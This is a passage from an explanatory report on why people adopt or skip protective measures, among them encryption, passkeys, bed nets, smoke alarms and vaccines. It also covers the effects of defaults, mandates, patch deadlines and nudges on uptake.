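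Newer software alone did not solve the problem. In a 2015 repetition described by BuzzFeed News, researchers tested ten pairs of people on Mailvelope, a PGP tool that works inside ordinary webmail, and nine pairs failed. Only one of those nine got as far as exchanging public keys. "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called," one participant said. Experimental tools that manage the keys for the user have done much better in tests, so the problem seems to lie more in PGP's design than in users' ability to learn. A later section covers messaging apps that encrypt by default.

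### Two-factor login and passkeys

Two-factor login is much easier than PGP, but few people use it when it is optional. X's *Account Security* reports that 2.6% of active accounts on X, then called Twitter, had it turned on in the second half of 2021, the latest period with a published figure. That was up from 2.5% six months earlier, a relative increase that X puts at 6.3%. At that rate, two-factor login would take about 24 years to reach half of all accounts. Few platforms publish such figures, and people may take more care with a bank account than with a social media account.

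Passkeys have spread much faster. A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on a device such as a phone or computer. The user typically unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. It works only on the genuine site, so a fake site cannot collect it. In October 2025, the FIDO Alliance published data from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On average, 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one.

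Effort is the most likely reason for the difference. Two-factor login adds a step, while passkeys cut sign-in time by 73%, according to the FIDO Alliance. In its 2026 survey, 47% of people said they were likely to abandon a purchase or sign-in if they forgot their password. Many people therefore care about a faster login even if they never think about phishing. The comparison is rough because the nine companies had been offering passkeys for one to three years, and their figures are almost four years newer than X's.

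The survey also found that 75% of people had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts and 49% used passkeys whenever possible or most of the time. The 75% figure is higher than the 36% because it counts people instead of accounts. Someone with passkeys on two of 25 accounts counts as an adopter but has 23 accounts without one. Even an account with a passkey often still accepts the old password, which a thief can steal. The FIDO Alliance found the same problem in workplaces. Of 1,400 organizations with at least 500 employees, 68% had deployed passkeys or were deploying or testing them, but in 57% most employees still signed in with a password, with or without a second factor.

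### Bed nets at 60 cents

Surveys and platform statistics cannot isolate the effect of price, because people who pay for protection differ from people who don't. *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) isolated it with a randomized trial in western Kenya. The researchers supplied 16 prenatal clinics with insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and randomly assigned each clinic one of four prices. An unsubsidized net cost $5 to $7, so even the highest price was a 90% discount. Weeks later, the researchers visited some of the women at home without warning to check whether they were using the nets.

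| Price | Women who took a net | Women who took a net and were using it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | 70% |
| $0.15 | 92% | 52% |
| $0.30 | 82% | 43% |
| $0.60 | 41% | 15% |

The 60-cent price had a large and statistically clear effect on both uptake and use. The effects of the lower prices on use are less certain because the trial had few clinics and small samples.

Cohen and Dupas found no evidence that charging for nets screens out people who will not use them, or that people value a net more because they paid for it, as supporters of charging had argued. They held a surprise lottery for women who had already put their money on the counter, giving some a discount or a free net. Those who ended up paying less were about as likely to use the net as those who paid in full. Women who paid were also no sicker than the average patient, so charging did not direct nets to those who needed them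 most.

Herley's theory does not fit this case well. In parts of Africa where malaria is the leading cause of death among young children, treated nets cut child deaths by at least a fifth, a benefit worth far more than 60 cents to a family. Most people in the area had heard of the nets and knew their normal price, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Cohen and Dupas think the women were short of cash or credit.

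The nets also protect neighbors, because they kill mosquitoes and leave fewer infected people for mosquitoes to bite. Researchers estimate that strong protection for a whole community requires at least 50% coverage. If everyone behaved like the women in the trial, free nets would bring coverage well above that level, but charging even 30 cents would leave it below. According to J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?*, this trial and similar ones helped persuade policymakers to lower fees for preventive health products.

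Making the nets free did not remove every obstacle. Across all prices, the visitors found only 57% of the nets hanging. Families who sleep in their living room have to put the net up every evening and take it down every morning.

### Dead batteries

Some households disable or neglect protective tools after installing them, as happens with smoke alarms. Most American homes have at least one alarm, but when an alarm fails to sound in a fire, the usual reason is a missing, disconnected or dead battery. Some owners take the battery out because cooking sets off the alarm or the low-battery chirp wakes them at night, then forget to replace it because the alarm looks much the same without one.

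The share of alarms that work in the long run depends on how fast they fail and how fast owners repair them. If a fraction f of working alarms fails each year and owners fix a fraction r of the broken ones, the share that works settles at

r / (r + f)

If 10% of working smoke alarms fail each year and owners fix half of the broken ones, 83% work at any given time. If owners fix only a tenth, the share falls to 50%, even if every home has an alarm. A count of alarms sold or installed would not show the difference. Sealed batteries designed to last ten years lower the failure rate, and alarms that are easy to silence during cooking give owners less reason to disable them.

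### What a better product can fix

People skip protective tools because the tools take effort or cost money, because they doubt the threat, or because much of the benefit goes to others. Designers can do more about effort than about the other causes. Passkeys, tools that manage encryption keys, and sealed batteries all reduce the user's work, and passkeys are also faster than the passwords they replace.

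Better engineering can lower a tool's price, but the bed-net trial suggests that where people have little cash, even a low price is not enough and someone else has to pay. A cheaper factory process might bring a $6 net down to $3, and most of the women in the trial would still have been unable or unwilling to buy it. Price is a smaller problem for software, which costs almost nothing to copy, than for air filters or masks.

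Doubts about the threat are harder to remove, partly because they are often reasonable. Herley warned that useful advice about very rare attacks may be impossible to design, since everyone must make the effort to follow it and almost nobody benefits. This problem is extreme for defenses against an engineered pandemic. Suppose a pocket air tester costs $100 a year in money and trouble, the yearly chance of catching the disease is 0.1%, avoiding infection is worth $50,000 to the owner, and the tester halves the risk. The expected benefit is $25 a year, so even someone who fully believes the warnings has reason not to buy one. A tester that also detected ordinary flu might still be worth buying, as clean air can be.

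The same example shows that better design isn't enough when most of the benefit goes to others. If each infection the tester prevents also spares four other people, the tester's total benefit is $125 a year, which is more than it costs, but the owner receives only $25 of that. A more accurate tester would increase both numbers, but most of the gain would still go to other people. To close the gap, someone has to subsidize the tester, require it, or build the protection into places where people already spend their time.

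## Why people refuse or postpone vaccines

For decades, US public programs have paid for measles vaccines when families cannot, and every state has required the vaccine for school, with exemptions. Epidemiologists also know roughly how much coverage is needed to stop measles from spreading, so they can compare that level with actual coverage.

### Coverage and need

At an R0 of 15, about 96% of people need both doses to stop measles from spreading. In the 2025–26 school year, 92.4% of US kindergartners had received both doses, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). *Measles Update* puts the figure for 2019–20 at 95.2%. The share of kindergartners without full vaccination rose by more than half in those six years, from 4.8% to 7.6%. Worldwide, 84% of children received a first dose in 2025 and 77% a second, according to UNICEF's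 *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026).

Uptake is lower still for vaccines that adults have to decide whether to get again every year. In CDC surveys for the 2024–25 season, just under half of US adults had gotten a flu vaccine and fewer than a quarter had gotten that season's Covid vaccine.

| Vaccine and group | Coverage | Coverage needed to stop the spread |
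|---|---|---|
| Measles, US kindergartners, 2025–26 | 92.4% | 96% |
| Measles, second dose, children worldwide, 2025 | 77% | 96% |
| Flu, US adults, 2024–25 | Just under half | 43% to 83% |
| Covid, US adults, 2024–25 | Under a quarter | No level is enough for long |

The range for flu comes from an R0 of 1.35 to 1.5 and the 40% to 60% efficacy typical when the vaccine matches the virus. In a good year, the United States may therefore not be far from the threshold. Protection against catching Covid fades within months, so the Covid vaccine is now close to a private defense, and low uptake mostly harms unvaccinated people.

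The vaccination shortfall has led to more measles cases. By December 3, 2026, CDC had confirmed 6,943 US cases for the year, three times the 2,289 in 2025. *Measles Update* reports that 96% of patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. CDC listed 12 deaths, and state health departments listed at least 15. The gaps in immunity are older than the current outbreaks. HealthDay's *Measles cases set 35-year US record with months to go* (2026) reports that half the patients were aged 5 to 19 and 30% were adults, and quotes an expert who blames years of undervaccination in some communities.

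The United States had counted measles as eliminated since 2000. A country loses elimination status when the same strain circulates there without a break for at least 12 months. On November 17, 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) withdrew that status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026). Canada had lost it a year earlier but has since stopped the outbreak responsible, so the loss is reversible. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) gives a total of 58,213 cases and 82 deaths in the Americas by November 13. The largest outbreak was in Guatemala, where PAHO (2026) counted 28,543 cases by mid-July, nearly two thirds of the region's total at that point.

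### What an average hides

Measles spreads where coverage is far below average, even though the US average of 92.4% is only a few points short of the goal. Suppose 95% of a state's pupils have had both doses, and pupils infect only their schoolmates. If every school had 95% coverage, each case would infect about 1.2 others. If instead a tenth of the schools had 70% coverage and the rest had 97.8%, the average would be the same. Each case would infect 0.8 others in the well-vaccinated schools, where outbreaks would die out, but 4.8 in the others.

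The measles outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. CDC defines an outbreak as three or more related cases. Outbreaks account for 95% of US cases in 2026, and the 43 that began that year had averaged about 120 cases each by early December. Todd County has most of Minnesota's cases, and almost none of the state's patients had received both vaccine doses. Webster's *U.S. loses measles elimination status* (2026) identifies Lancaster County as the center of Pennsylvania's outbreak. In Mexico, the state of Chihuahua had 70% of the cases in 2025, according to Outbreak News Today's *Mexico measles continue into 2026* (2026). South Carolina's outbreak reached 997 cases before the state declared it over in April 2026 (Respiratory Therapy, 2026).

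### Refusal, delay and lack of access

Low coverage can mean that parents refuse a vaccine, put it off or cannot get it. US school figures give a rough estimate of how many refuse. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing the measles series in 2025–26, while about 155,000 had an exemption from at least one vaccine. Even if every exempt child was among those 280,000, the other 125,000, or 45%, had no exemption. Some were between doses, some had started school during a grace period, and some were fully vaccinated but had lost the paperwork.

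Most of the exemptions probably reflect refusal. Education Week (2026) reports that the vast majority are nonmedical and that the national rate, now 4.2%, has set a record four years in a row. But an exemption is an imperfect sign of refusal, since it may cover a different vaccine, and some parents may sign the form because it is easier than a clinic visit.

If every child without an exemption had both doses, national coverage would be at least 95.8%, so refusal alone does not yet keep the country far from the 95% threshold. But exemptions exceed 5% in 24 states. If the exempt children there lack the measles vaccine, those states would fall short of 95% even if every other child were fully vaccinated.

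Worldwide, access is a much larger part of the problem. About 13.5 million infants received no vaccine in 2025, and another 7.3 million started the schedule but stopped before their first measles dose. Together they make up nearly all the children who missed that dose. More than half of the infants with no vaccine live in fragile or conflict-affected places, which have only about a third of the world's children. In Sudan, first-dose measles coverage rose by 22 percentage points in one year when services improved, despite the war. Coverage would probably not have risen that fast unless most parents already wanted the vaccine. UNICEF does see rising hesitancy and weaker political commitment in richer countries where vaccines are easy to get.

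Delay was most visible with the first Covid vaccines. In December 2020, 39% of US adults told KFF, a health policy organization, that they would wait and see how the vaccine worked for others, and 15% said they would definitely not take it. By May 2021, the share who were waiting had fallen to 12%, but 13% still definitely refused. Most of those who delayed changed their minds fairly quickly, within five months, but that is slow compared with the spread of a virus that doubles every week.

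Delaying childhood vaccines leaves a much larger share of people unprotected in places where young children gather than in the population as a whole. If a tenth of children get their measles doses two years late, the delay leaves only about 0.25% of the whole population unprotected at any moment, but a tenth of the toddlers in a day care center.

### Five reasons and how far they can be changed

Betsch and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond confidence*, sort the psychological causes of low uptake into five, known as the 5C:

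- Confidence is trust in the vaccine, in the people who deliver it and in the authorities who recommend it.
- Complacency is the belief that the disease is not dangerous enough to bother about.
- Constraints are practical obstacles such as cost, distance or clinic hours.
- Calculation is the habit of looking up and weighing the risks before deciding.
- Collective responsibility is the willingness to take a vaccine to protect other people.

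A British public health employee interviewed in *Programme providers' perceptions of local variation in childhood vaccination uptake* says that "a little bit of complacency has probably snuck in" because few parents have seen the diseases. The same employee describes parents who treat the schedule as a "pick 'n' mix". In *'Get your own house in order'*, a study of group discussions with parents who do not vaccinate, several parents reject collective responsibility outright. They regard the vaccine as a risk to their own child and think it is wrong to ask them to take that risk for someone else's child.

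Four of the five causes are states of mind, but there is little evidence that information and persuasion raise vaccination much. *Increasing Vaccination* (Brewer et al., 2017), a research review, found few randomized trials that had changed what people thought or felt about vaccines, and those few had hardly increased uptake. The most effective approach was to leave people's opinions alone and make it easier to act on the good intentions they already had, for example with reminders or pre-booked appointments. In a 2010 trial at an American university, 45% of employees got a flu shot when the organizers had already booked them a time, compared with 33% of those who had to book for themselves.

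*Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating children at school by default, suggests why persuasion has so little effect. Parents who refuse vaccines often know more about them than parents who accept, even if some of what they believe is false. Emphatic denials that a vaccine is dangerous can also make it seem more dangerous.

The 5C account and the review are compatible, because surveys can show that confident people vaccinate more even though confidence may be very hard to raise. Low confidence could be the most important cause of refusal and also the least useful one to target. The success of reminders and bookings shows that many unvaccinated people are willing, which is consistent with the fact that 45% of incompletely vaccinated kindergartners have no exemption. Making vaccination more convenient does much less for families who have decided against it, and these families are the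 most likely to live near each other.

### The vaccination game

Calculation has received the most mathematical attention of the five causes because it seems to limit what free choice can achieve. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) models parents who consider only their own child's risks. Each parent has less reason to vaccinate as more of the others do, as with patching in August and Tunca's model.

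Let r be the perceived risk of harm from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of harm from a case of the disease. Let π(p) be the chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease when coverage is p. Vaccinating is the better choice when r is less than π(p), and skipping it is better when r is greater. Coverage settles at the level p* where the two options are equally good:

π(p*) = r

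To find π(p), suppose that the vaccine works perfectly, that children receive it at birth, and that the disease stays in circulation at a steady level. Each case then infects exactly one other person on average, which requires the susceptible share of the population to be 1/R0. In Bauch and Earn's model, the same share of each generation escapes both vaccination and infection for life. A share 1 − p begins life unprotected, so a share 1 − p − 1/R0 catches the disease. Dividing by 1 − p gives an unvaccinated child's risk:

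π(p) = 1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − p))

Setting this equal to r and solving for coverage gives

p* = 1 − 1 / (R0 × (1 − r))

Critical coverage for a perfect vaccine is 1 − 1/R0. p* is below this level whenever the vaccine seems to carry any risk, because 1 − r is then less than 1. Coverage falls to zero if r is higher than an unvaccinated child's risk when nobody vaccinates, which is 93.3% for an R0 of 15.

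| Perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease (r) | Coverage at an R0 of 15 | Share of the population that catches the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.3% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 92.6% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 33% | 60% |
| 93.3% or more | 0% | 93.3% |

The table suggests that self-interest alone would reduce measles vaccination less than the usual accounts imply. *Game theory explains why reasonable parents make vaccine choices*, an article from the vaccine alliance Gavi, presents hesitancy as the predictable result of badly aligned incentives. But serious harm from the measles vaccine is at least a thousand times rarer than serious harm from measles, so r is 0.1% or less. If selfish parents judged that risk accurately, vaccination would stop less than a hundredth of a percentage point short of the threshold. This would prevent eradication, as Bauch and Earn argue,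 but hardly anyone would fall ill. A large shortfall requires parents to overestimate the vaccine's risk or to find vaccination very inconvenient, which has the same effect as a higher r.

The formula predicts the US figure of 92.4% if every parent thinks the vaccine is about 12% as dangerous as measles. The same figure would result if 92.4% of parents never gave the matter much thought and the rest firmly believed the vaccine was worse than the disease. The second description is probably closer to the truth, given the stable core of Covid refusers and the clustering of measles cases.

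Vaccine scares are a better test because perceived risk changes quickly. Whooping cough vaccination in England and Wales fell from about 80% to about 30% in the 1970s after reports that the vaccine caused brain damage. *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning* found that a free-riding model in which parents also imitate each other fitted the coverage data from this scare and the later measles vaccine scare. The test is not very demanding, since the modelers chose how perceived risk would rise and fall. Bauch and Earn also predict that coverage recovers slowly even after fears have greatly eased.

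The incentive to wait is stronger for a disease that has not yet appeared. *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003) studied voluntary vaccination against a possible bioterrorist attack. The old smallpox vaccine killed roughly one in a million first-time recipients, and smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A purely selfish person should therefore accept the vaccine in advance only if their chance of ever catching smallpox is above about 1 in 300,000. Someone who thinks an attack is unlikely, or who expects to get the vaccine in time after an attack begins, has reason to decline. Someone deciding whether to buy a pocket air tester would face a similar choice.

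### Habit, trust and care for others

Many more people vaccinate than models of pure self-interest predict. *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* describes a recent model in which free riding usually holds voluntary coverage below 30%. World coverage for the first measles dose is 84%, almost three times as high. School requirements explain part of the difference in some countries, but not all of it.

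De Donder, Llavador and colleagues (2024), in *Nash versus Kant*, used surveys in six countries to test the assumption that parents decide selfishly about vaccination. They asked parents how risky they thought the measles vaccine was and whether they had vaccinated their child, then calculated the coverage that selfish and cooperative parents would produce. A selfish parent does what is best for their own child, taking other parents' choices as fixed. A cooperative parent does what would be best for their child if all parents changed their behavior in the same proportion. The study calls cooperative parents Kantian, after the philosopher's rule that people should act only as they would want everyone to act. In all six countries, actual coverage was above the selfish prediction and the cooperative model fitted better. None of the six enforced a legal vaccination requirement when these parents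 made their choice, although US states had requirements with generous exemptions.

A better fit does not prove that the parents reasoned cooperatively. A father who follows the pediatrician's schedule without thinking about it would also look cooperative in this analysis. In a second survey in France and the United States, many parents said that protecting the whole community was a reason to vaccinate, but they may have said so because it sounds good.

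An earlier study of flu vaccination, which De Donder and colleagues summarize, found that people gave the risk of infecting others about a quarter of the weight they gave the risk to themselves. The study predicted coverage of 27% if everyone were selfish, 34% with the measured level of concern for others, and 46% if everyone chose what was best for the group, so concern for others closed a little over a third of the gap between selfish choices and the best ones for the group.

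Because of these motives, voluntary uptake can far exceed the level self-interest alone would produce, so the second premise of the objection is less certain than the vaccination game suggests. But the motives are less dependable than self-interest. A parent who vaccinates out of trust in doctors may stop after losing that trust, even if the risks have not changed.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is the main historical counterexample to pessimism about vaccines. It killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, but the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. *Dynamic Modeling of Vaccinating Behavior as a Function of Individual Beliefs* attributes this success to fear of the disease, which led to very high vaccine coverage. That is a fair account of many richer countries. When the WHO stepped up its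 campaign in 1967, it also aimed for high coverage, with a target of vaccinating at least 80% of the population in every affected country. This is about the critical coverage for an R0 of 5.

In some of the poorest places, smallpox was eradicated with fewer vaccinations. William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, was short of vaccine when an outbreak began in December 1966. He used missionaries with two-way radios to find out which villages had cases, and his team vaccinated people in and around those villages. Smallpox disappeared from the region within months, although fewer than half of its people had been vaccinated. In this method, which became known as ring vaccination, search teams looked for people with the rash, isolated them, and vaccinated their households, other contacts and neighbors so that the virus had no one left to infect.

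A small change to the formula for critical coverage shows how this lowers the coverage needed. If a share c of the population has a vaccine with efficacy E, and search teams prevent a share s of the remaining transmission, each case infects

R = R0 × (1 − cE) × (1 − s)

others. With an R0 of 5 and half the population immune, each case would infect 2.5 others without the teams. The outbreak shrinks if the teams prevent more than 60% of that transmission. If they prevent 75%, it is enough for just over 20% of the population to be immune in advance.

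Ring vaccination shifts most of the work from the public to the search teams, who have to be very thorough. If they find only half the cases and stop 90% of the transmission from those, they stop 45% of transmission overall, each case still infects about 1.4 others, and the outbreak grows. People near a case also have to accept the vaccine. In the Nigerian town of Abakaliki in 1967, 30 of the 32 people who caught smallpox in one outbreak belonged to a church that refused vaccination. In South Asia in the 1970s, during the final stage of eradication, some teams vaccinated people by force.

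The method also depended on the biology of smallpox. The rash was easy to recognize, patients rarely infected anyone before they felt ill, and the vaccine could still protect a person who received it within a few days of exposure. Measles is harder to contain this way because patients are contagious for about four days before the rash appears. If a pathogen were designed to spread quietly, like the one in the scenario Buterin answered, search teams would find almost no cases until it was too late. Early tests could reveal the hidden cases, but only among people who take them. If 40% of infected people test themselves early enough to infect nobody, and the teams find no other cases, testing alone can stop an outbreak only when R0 is below about 1.7.

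## What has raised adoption

Most low uptake figures are for protection that people or organizations had to choose and install themselves. Coverage has often passed 90% when a supplier built the protection in or switched it on, or when a government required it. Some of these successes started with coverage as low as that of the failures, and they are the best evidence against the claim that history shows low uptake.

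### Encryption on the web and in WhatsApp

When a web page is sent over HTTP, anyone who controls the network between the site and the visitor can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the page to prevent this. To offer HTTPS, a site's owner needs a certificate, a digital file that proves the site's identity to the browser. Before 2015, owners usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and remember to renew it.

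In September 2015, the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) issued the first certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free service whose software requests and renews certificates automatically. Three years later, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025), Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day, helped by Squarespace and Shopify, which run websites for other businesses and had added the service to their products. Browser makers also put pressure on site owners. Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025) reports that Google's Chrome browser started labeling HTTP sites "Not Secure" in 2018 and trying HTTPS first for typed addresses in 2021.

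*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Visitors did not have to do anything. Chrome's 2018 "Not secure" label cannot explain the first part of the rise, because more than half of pages already loaded over HTTPS by November 2016 (Chromium Blog, *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!*, 2016). Free certificates are a likelier cause of the early growth, though ISRG, which issues them through Let's Encrypt, does not claim all the credit. In Firefox data, the share rose from below 30% to only about 80% worldwide in roughly five years and has not grown since.

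Chrome's figures also stopped rising around 2020. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which certificates are hard to get. Some public sites could have switched easily, but nobody had paid attention to them. An attacker needs only one unencrypted visit, so Thompson and colleagues did not consider the problem solved at 95%.

In October 2026, Google made Chrome ask every user for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older label appeared only after the connection was made, and that users often missed it. The stricter default was practical only because a milder one had already succeeded. In 2015, the request would have appeared on more than half of all page visits, but in a 2025 trial the typical user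 saw it less than once a week.

WhatsApp changed faster because one company controlled the whole product. In November 2014, it began adding end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, to its Android app. By April 2016 it had turned on encryption for all its users, more than a billion people. They had no keys to manage and only had to keep the app up to date. WhatsApp also avoided a problem that had limited encrypted email, which works only if both people use it, by giving the feature to both sides of a conversation. But messages backed up to Google's or Apple's servers lacked this protection until 2021, when WhatsApp began offering it as an option.

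### Two-factor login and automatic updates

When two-factor login was optional on Twitter, only 2.6% of accounts used it. Google instead turned it on by default for many users. Fortune (2021) reported in October 2021 that Google would automatically enroll 150 million accounts by the end of the year and require two-factor login for YouTube creators. By February 2022, Google had enrolled more than 150 million people and required it of over 2 million creators. *Making you safer with 2SV* (Kim, 2022) reports that the number of compromised accounts in this group fell by 50%.

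SC Magazine instead reports that enrolled accounts were half as likely to be compromised as accounts Google had not enrolled. That comparison could overstate the effect of enrollment, because Google started with accounts that already had a suitable backup, such as a phone number, and their owners may have been more careful than average. Comparing the same accounts before and after enrollment would avoid that problem, but any change in criminal activity over those months could still affect the result.

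If the 50% figure is right, two-factor login would prevent about 1.3% of account thefts at 2.6% coverage and half of them at full coverage. The default setting therefore makes a large difference, but even universal adoption would not prevent the other half.

Automatic updates do the same for patches. In *Why Silent Updates Boost Browser Security*, Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei (2009) used Google's server logs to measure how quickly users of four browsers moved to new versions. After three weeks, 97% of Chrome users had the new version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome installed updates automatically, Firefox users had to approve them, and Opera users had to download the new version and reinstall. Duebendorfer worked for Google, but the browsers do rank by how little work updating took. The organizations that take months to patch their servers generally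 don't update them automatically, partly because they fear an update will break something.

### Seat belts

Cars had seat belts for years before most people wore them. US rules required belts in the front seats of all new cars by 1968. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, when no state required people to wear them, use stayed near 14%, according to Science Serving Society.

New York's seat belt law, the first in the country, took effect in December 1984. CDC reports that belt use in the state rose from 16% before the law to 57% three months after it, then fell to 46% after nine months. Other states followed, and The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Safety Belts*, a review of studies of such laws, found a median increase of 33 percentage points in observed use.

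Enforcement added to the effect. Under a "secondary" law, police can fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, while a "primary" law lets them stop it for the belt alone. The Community Guide found that belt use was a median of 14 percentage points higher in states with primary laws, and that campaigns of extra police patrols raised it by a median of 16 points. These figures come from different places with different starting levels of belt use, so they cannot simply be added.

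*The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (National Academies, 2007) credits laws and visible enforcement with most of the increase in US seat belt use since 1983, and notes that use took more than 25 years to rise just above 80%. Use was 91.3% in the latest annual survey by NHTSA, the US road safety agency (*Seat Belt Use in 2025*, 2026), and has hardly changed since 2022.

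The people who still do not wear seat belts are the ones who need them most. A seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45%. If belted and unbelted people had equally dangerous crashes, the 8.8% who went unbelted in 2024 would have made up about 15% of daytime front-seat deaths, but they made up 39.7%. The National Academies' review lists drinking drivers, young men and people on the road late at night among those least likely to wear one.

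This also explains why the early laws saved fewer lives than the increase in use would suggest. Raising use from 14% to 47% should cut deaths by

1 − (1 − 0.47 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.14 × 0.45)

or about 16%, if everyone runs the same risk. The median reduction in the studies that The Community Guide reviewed was 9%. Safer drivers probably obeyed first. A rise in coverage can therefore overstate the rise in protection, a problem that would also affect a patching rule if the best-run companies were the first to comply.

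### School requirements and Covid certificates

Vaccine mandates usually start from much higher coverage than seat-belt laws did, so they have less room to raise it. California stopped accepting parents' personal beliefs as a reason for skipping school vaccines in July 2016, after a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland. Cassandra Pingali and colleagues (2019) found that the share of kindergartners without all required vaccines fell from 9.8% in 2013 to 4.9% in 2017. The law was only one cause. In 2014 the state had begun requiring parents to talk to a health professional before claiming an exemption. A 2015 campaign also taught school staff to correctly apply a rule that lets schools admit children who lack some doses but are not yet overdue for them, because staff had been admitting children who did not qualify.

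Some California parents instead got medical exemptions, which rose from 0.2% of kindergartners before the law to 0.7% two years later. In 2019 the state passed another law letting officials review doctors who granted unusually many exemptions.

Italy increased the number of compulsory childhood vaccines from four to ten in 2017, with fines for parents and exclusion from nursery school for unvaccinated children. The share of two-year-olds who had received a first measles dose rose from 87.3% in 2016 to 94.5% in 2019. Italy also had a large measles outbreak in 2017, which may have persuaded some parents to vaccinate their children even without the law.

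France increased the number of compulsory vaccines from three to eleven for children born from January 2018. Uptake rose most for the meningitis C vaccine, which doctors had recommended for years with little success. Daniel Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues (2019) found that the share of infants who had received a first dose rose from about 39% to about 76% in one year. Uptake of the combination vaccine, which most French parents already accepted, rose only from 93% to 99%.

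Covid certificates raised vaccination by making daily life inconvenient for people without them. In the summer of 2021, France began requiring proof of vaccination, recovery or a recent negative test in places such as restaurants and long-distance trains. *The effect of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake* (Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer, 2022) compared each of six countries that introduced certificates with a weighted mix of similar countries that had none. For France, it estimated about 56,000 extra doses per million people in the weeks between the announcement and the start of the rule, and another 72,000 per million afterward, for a total of about 13 doses per 100 people.

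Mills and Rüttenauer also found increases in Israel, Italy and Switzerland, but no clear effect in Germany, where uptake was already average, or in Denmark, where vaccine was scarce when certificates were introduced. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2022) used a different method and estimated that by the end of 2021 certificates had raised the vaccinated share of the population by 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. The results differ for Germany, but both studies found a substantial effect where many people had been putting off vaccination.

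### Deadlines for software

Governments have less experience requiring organizations to patch. The best evidence comes from CISA, whose binding directives apply to federal civilian agencies. After one of the first directives, the average time agencies took to patch critical flaws fell from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. In 2021, CISA began setting a deadline for each flaw in its catalog of exploited flaws. Two years later, The Record quoted a CISA official as saying that the share of these flaws exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%.

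Those figures come from the agency that issued the orders. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) provides an outside check, using Bitsight's scans of Internet-facing systems. When critical flaws had a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% of them on time, while other organizations, for which the deadlines are only advice, fixed 34.2%. Across all deadlines, the difference averaged about 15 percentage points. Federal agencies differ from companies in other ways too, so the deadlines may not account for the whole difference.

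Federal agencies still missed many deadlines. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 directive made agencies report their progress but did not penalize them for being late. Its effect seems to have come from a clear order and regular reporting, which the English health service lacked before WannaCry.

On June 10, CISA (2026) announced a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws faster and lets them defer the rest. It sorts flaws by four criteria: whether the system faces the Internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. CyberScoop reports that an agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four and must check whether someone has already broken in. The deadlines apply from December 7, 2026, after a 180-day preparation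 period, and there are no results yet. Companies that sell cloud services to the government must adopt matching rules by the same date, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves those companies.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates suppliers rather than users. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. From December 11, 2027, when the main requirements apply, they will also have to provide security updates for at least five years in most cases and, where applicable, install them automatically unless the user opts out. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the law works, it will make the browser makers' voluntary practice a legal minimum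 for products such as cameras and routers, whose owners rarely think about patches.

### Reminders and free masks

Governments and companies can also encourage adoption while leaving the choice to individuals. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2022) tested 22 kinds of text message on almost 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers in the United States. In the group that got no message, 29.4% received a flu shot at Walmart within three months. The messages raised this by an average of two percentage points. Among 690,000 people, that would be nearly 14,000 extra vaccinations, which is probably good value because texts cost so little, but an effect of this size would not raise adoption from 30% to 80%.

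Two points is typical for measures of this kind. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. The average effect was 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals, but 1.4 points in trials run by two large US "nudge units", which tested ideas for government agencies. Much of the difference arose because journals are more likely to publish large effects, so the nudge-unit trials are the better guide for planning.

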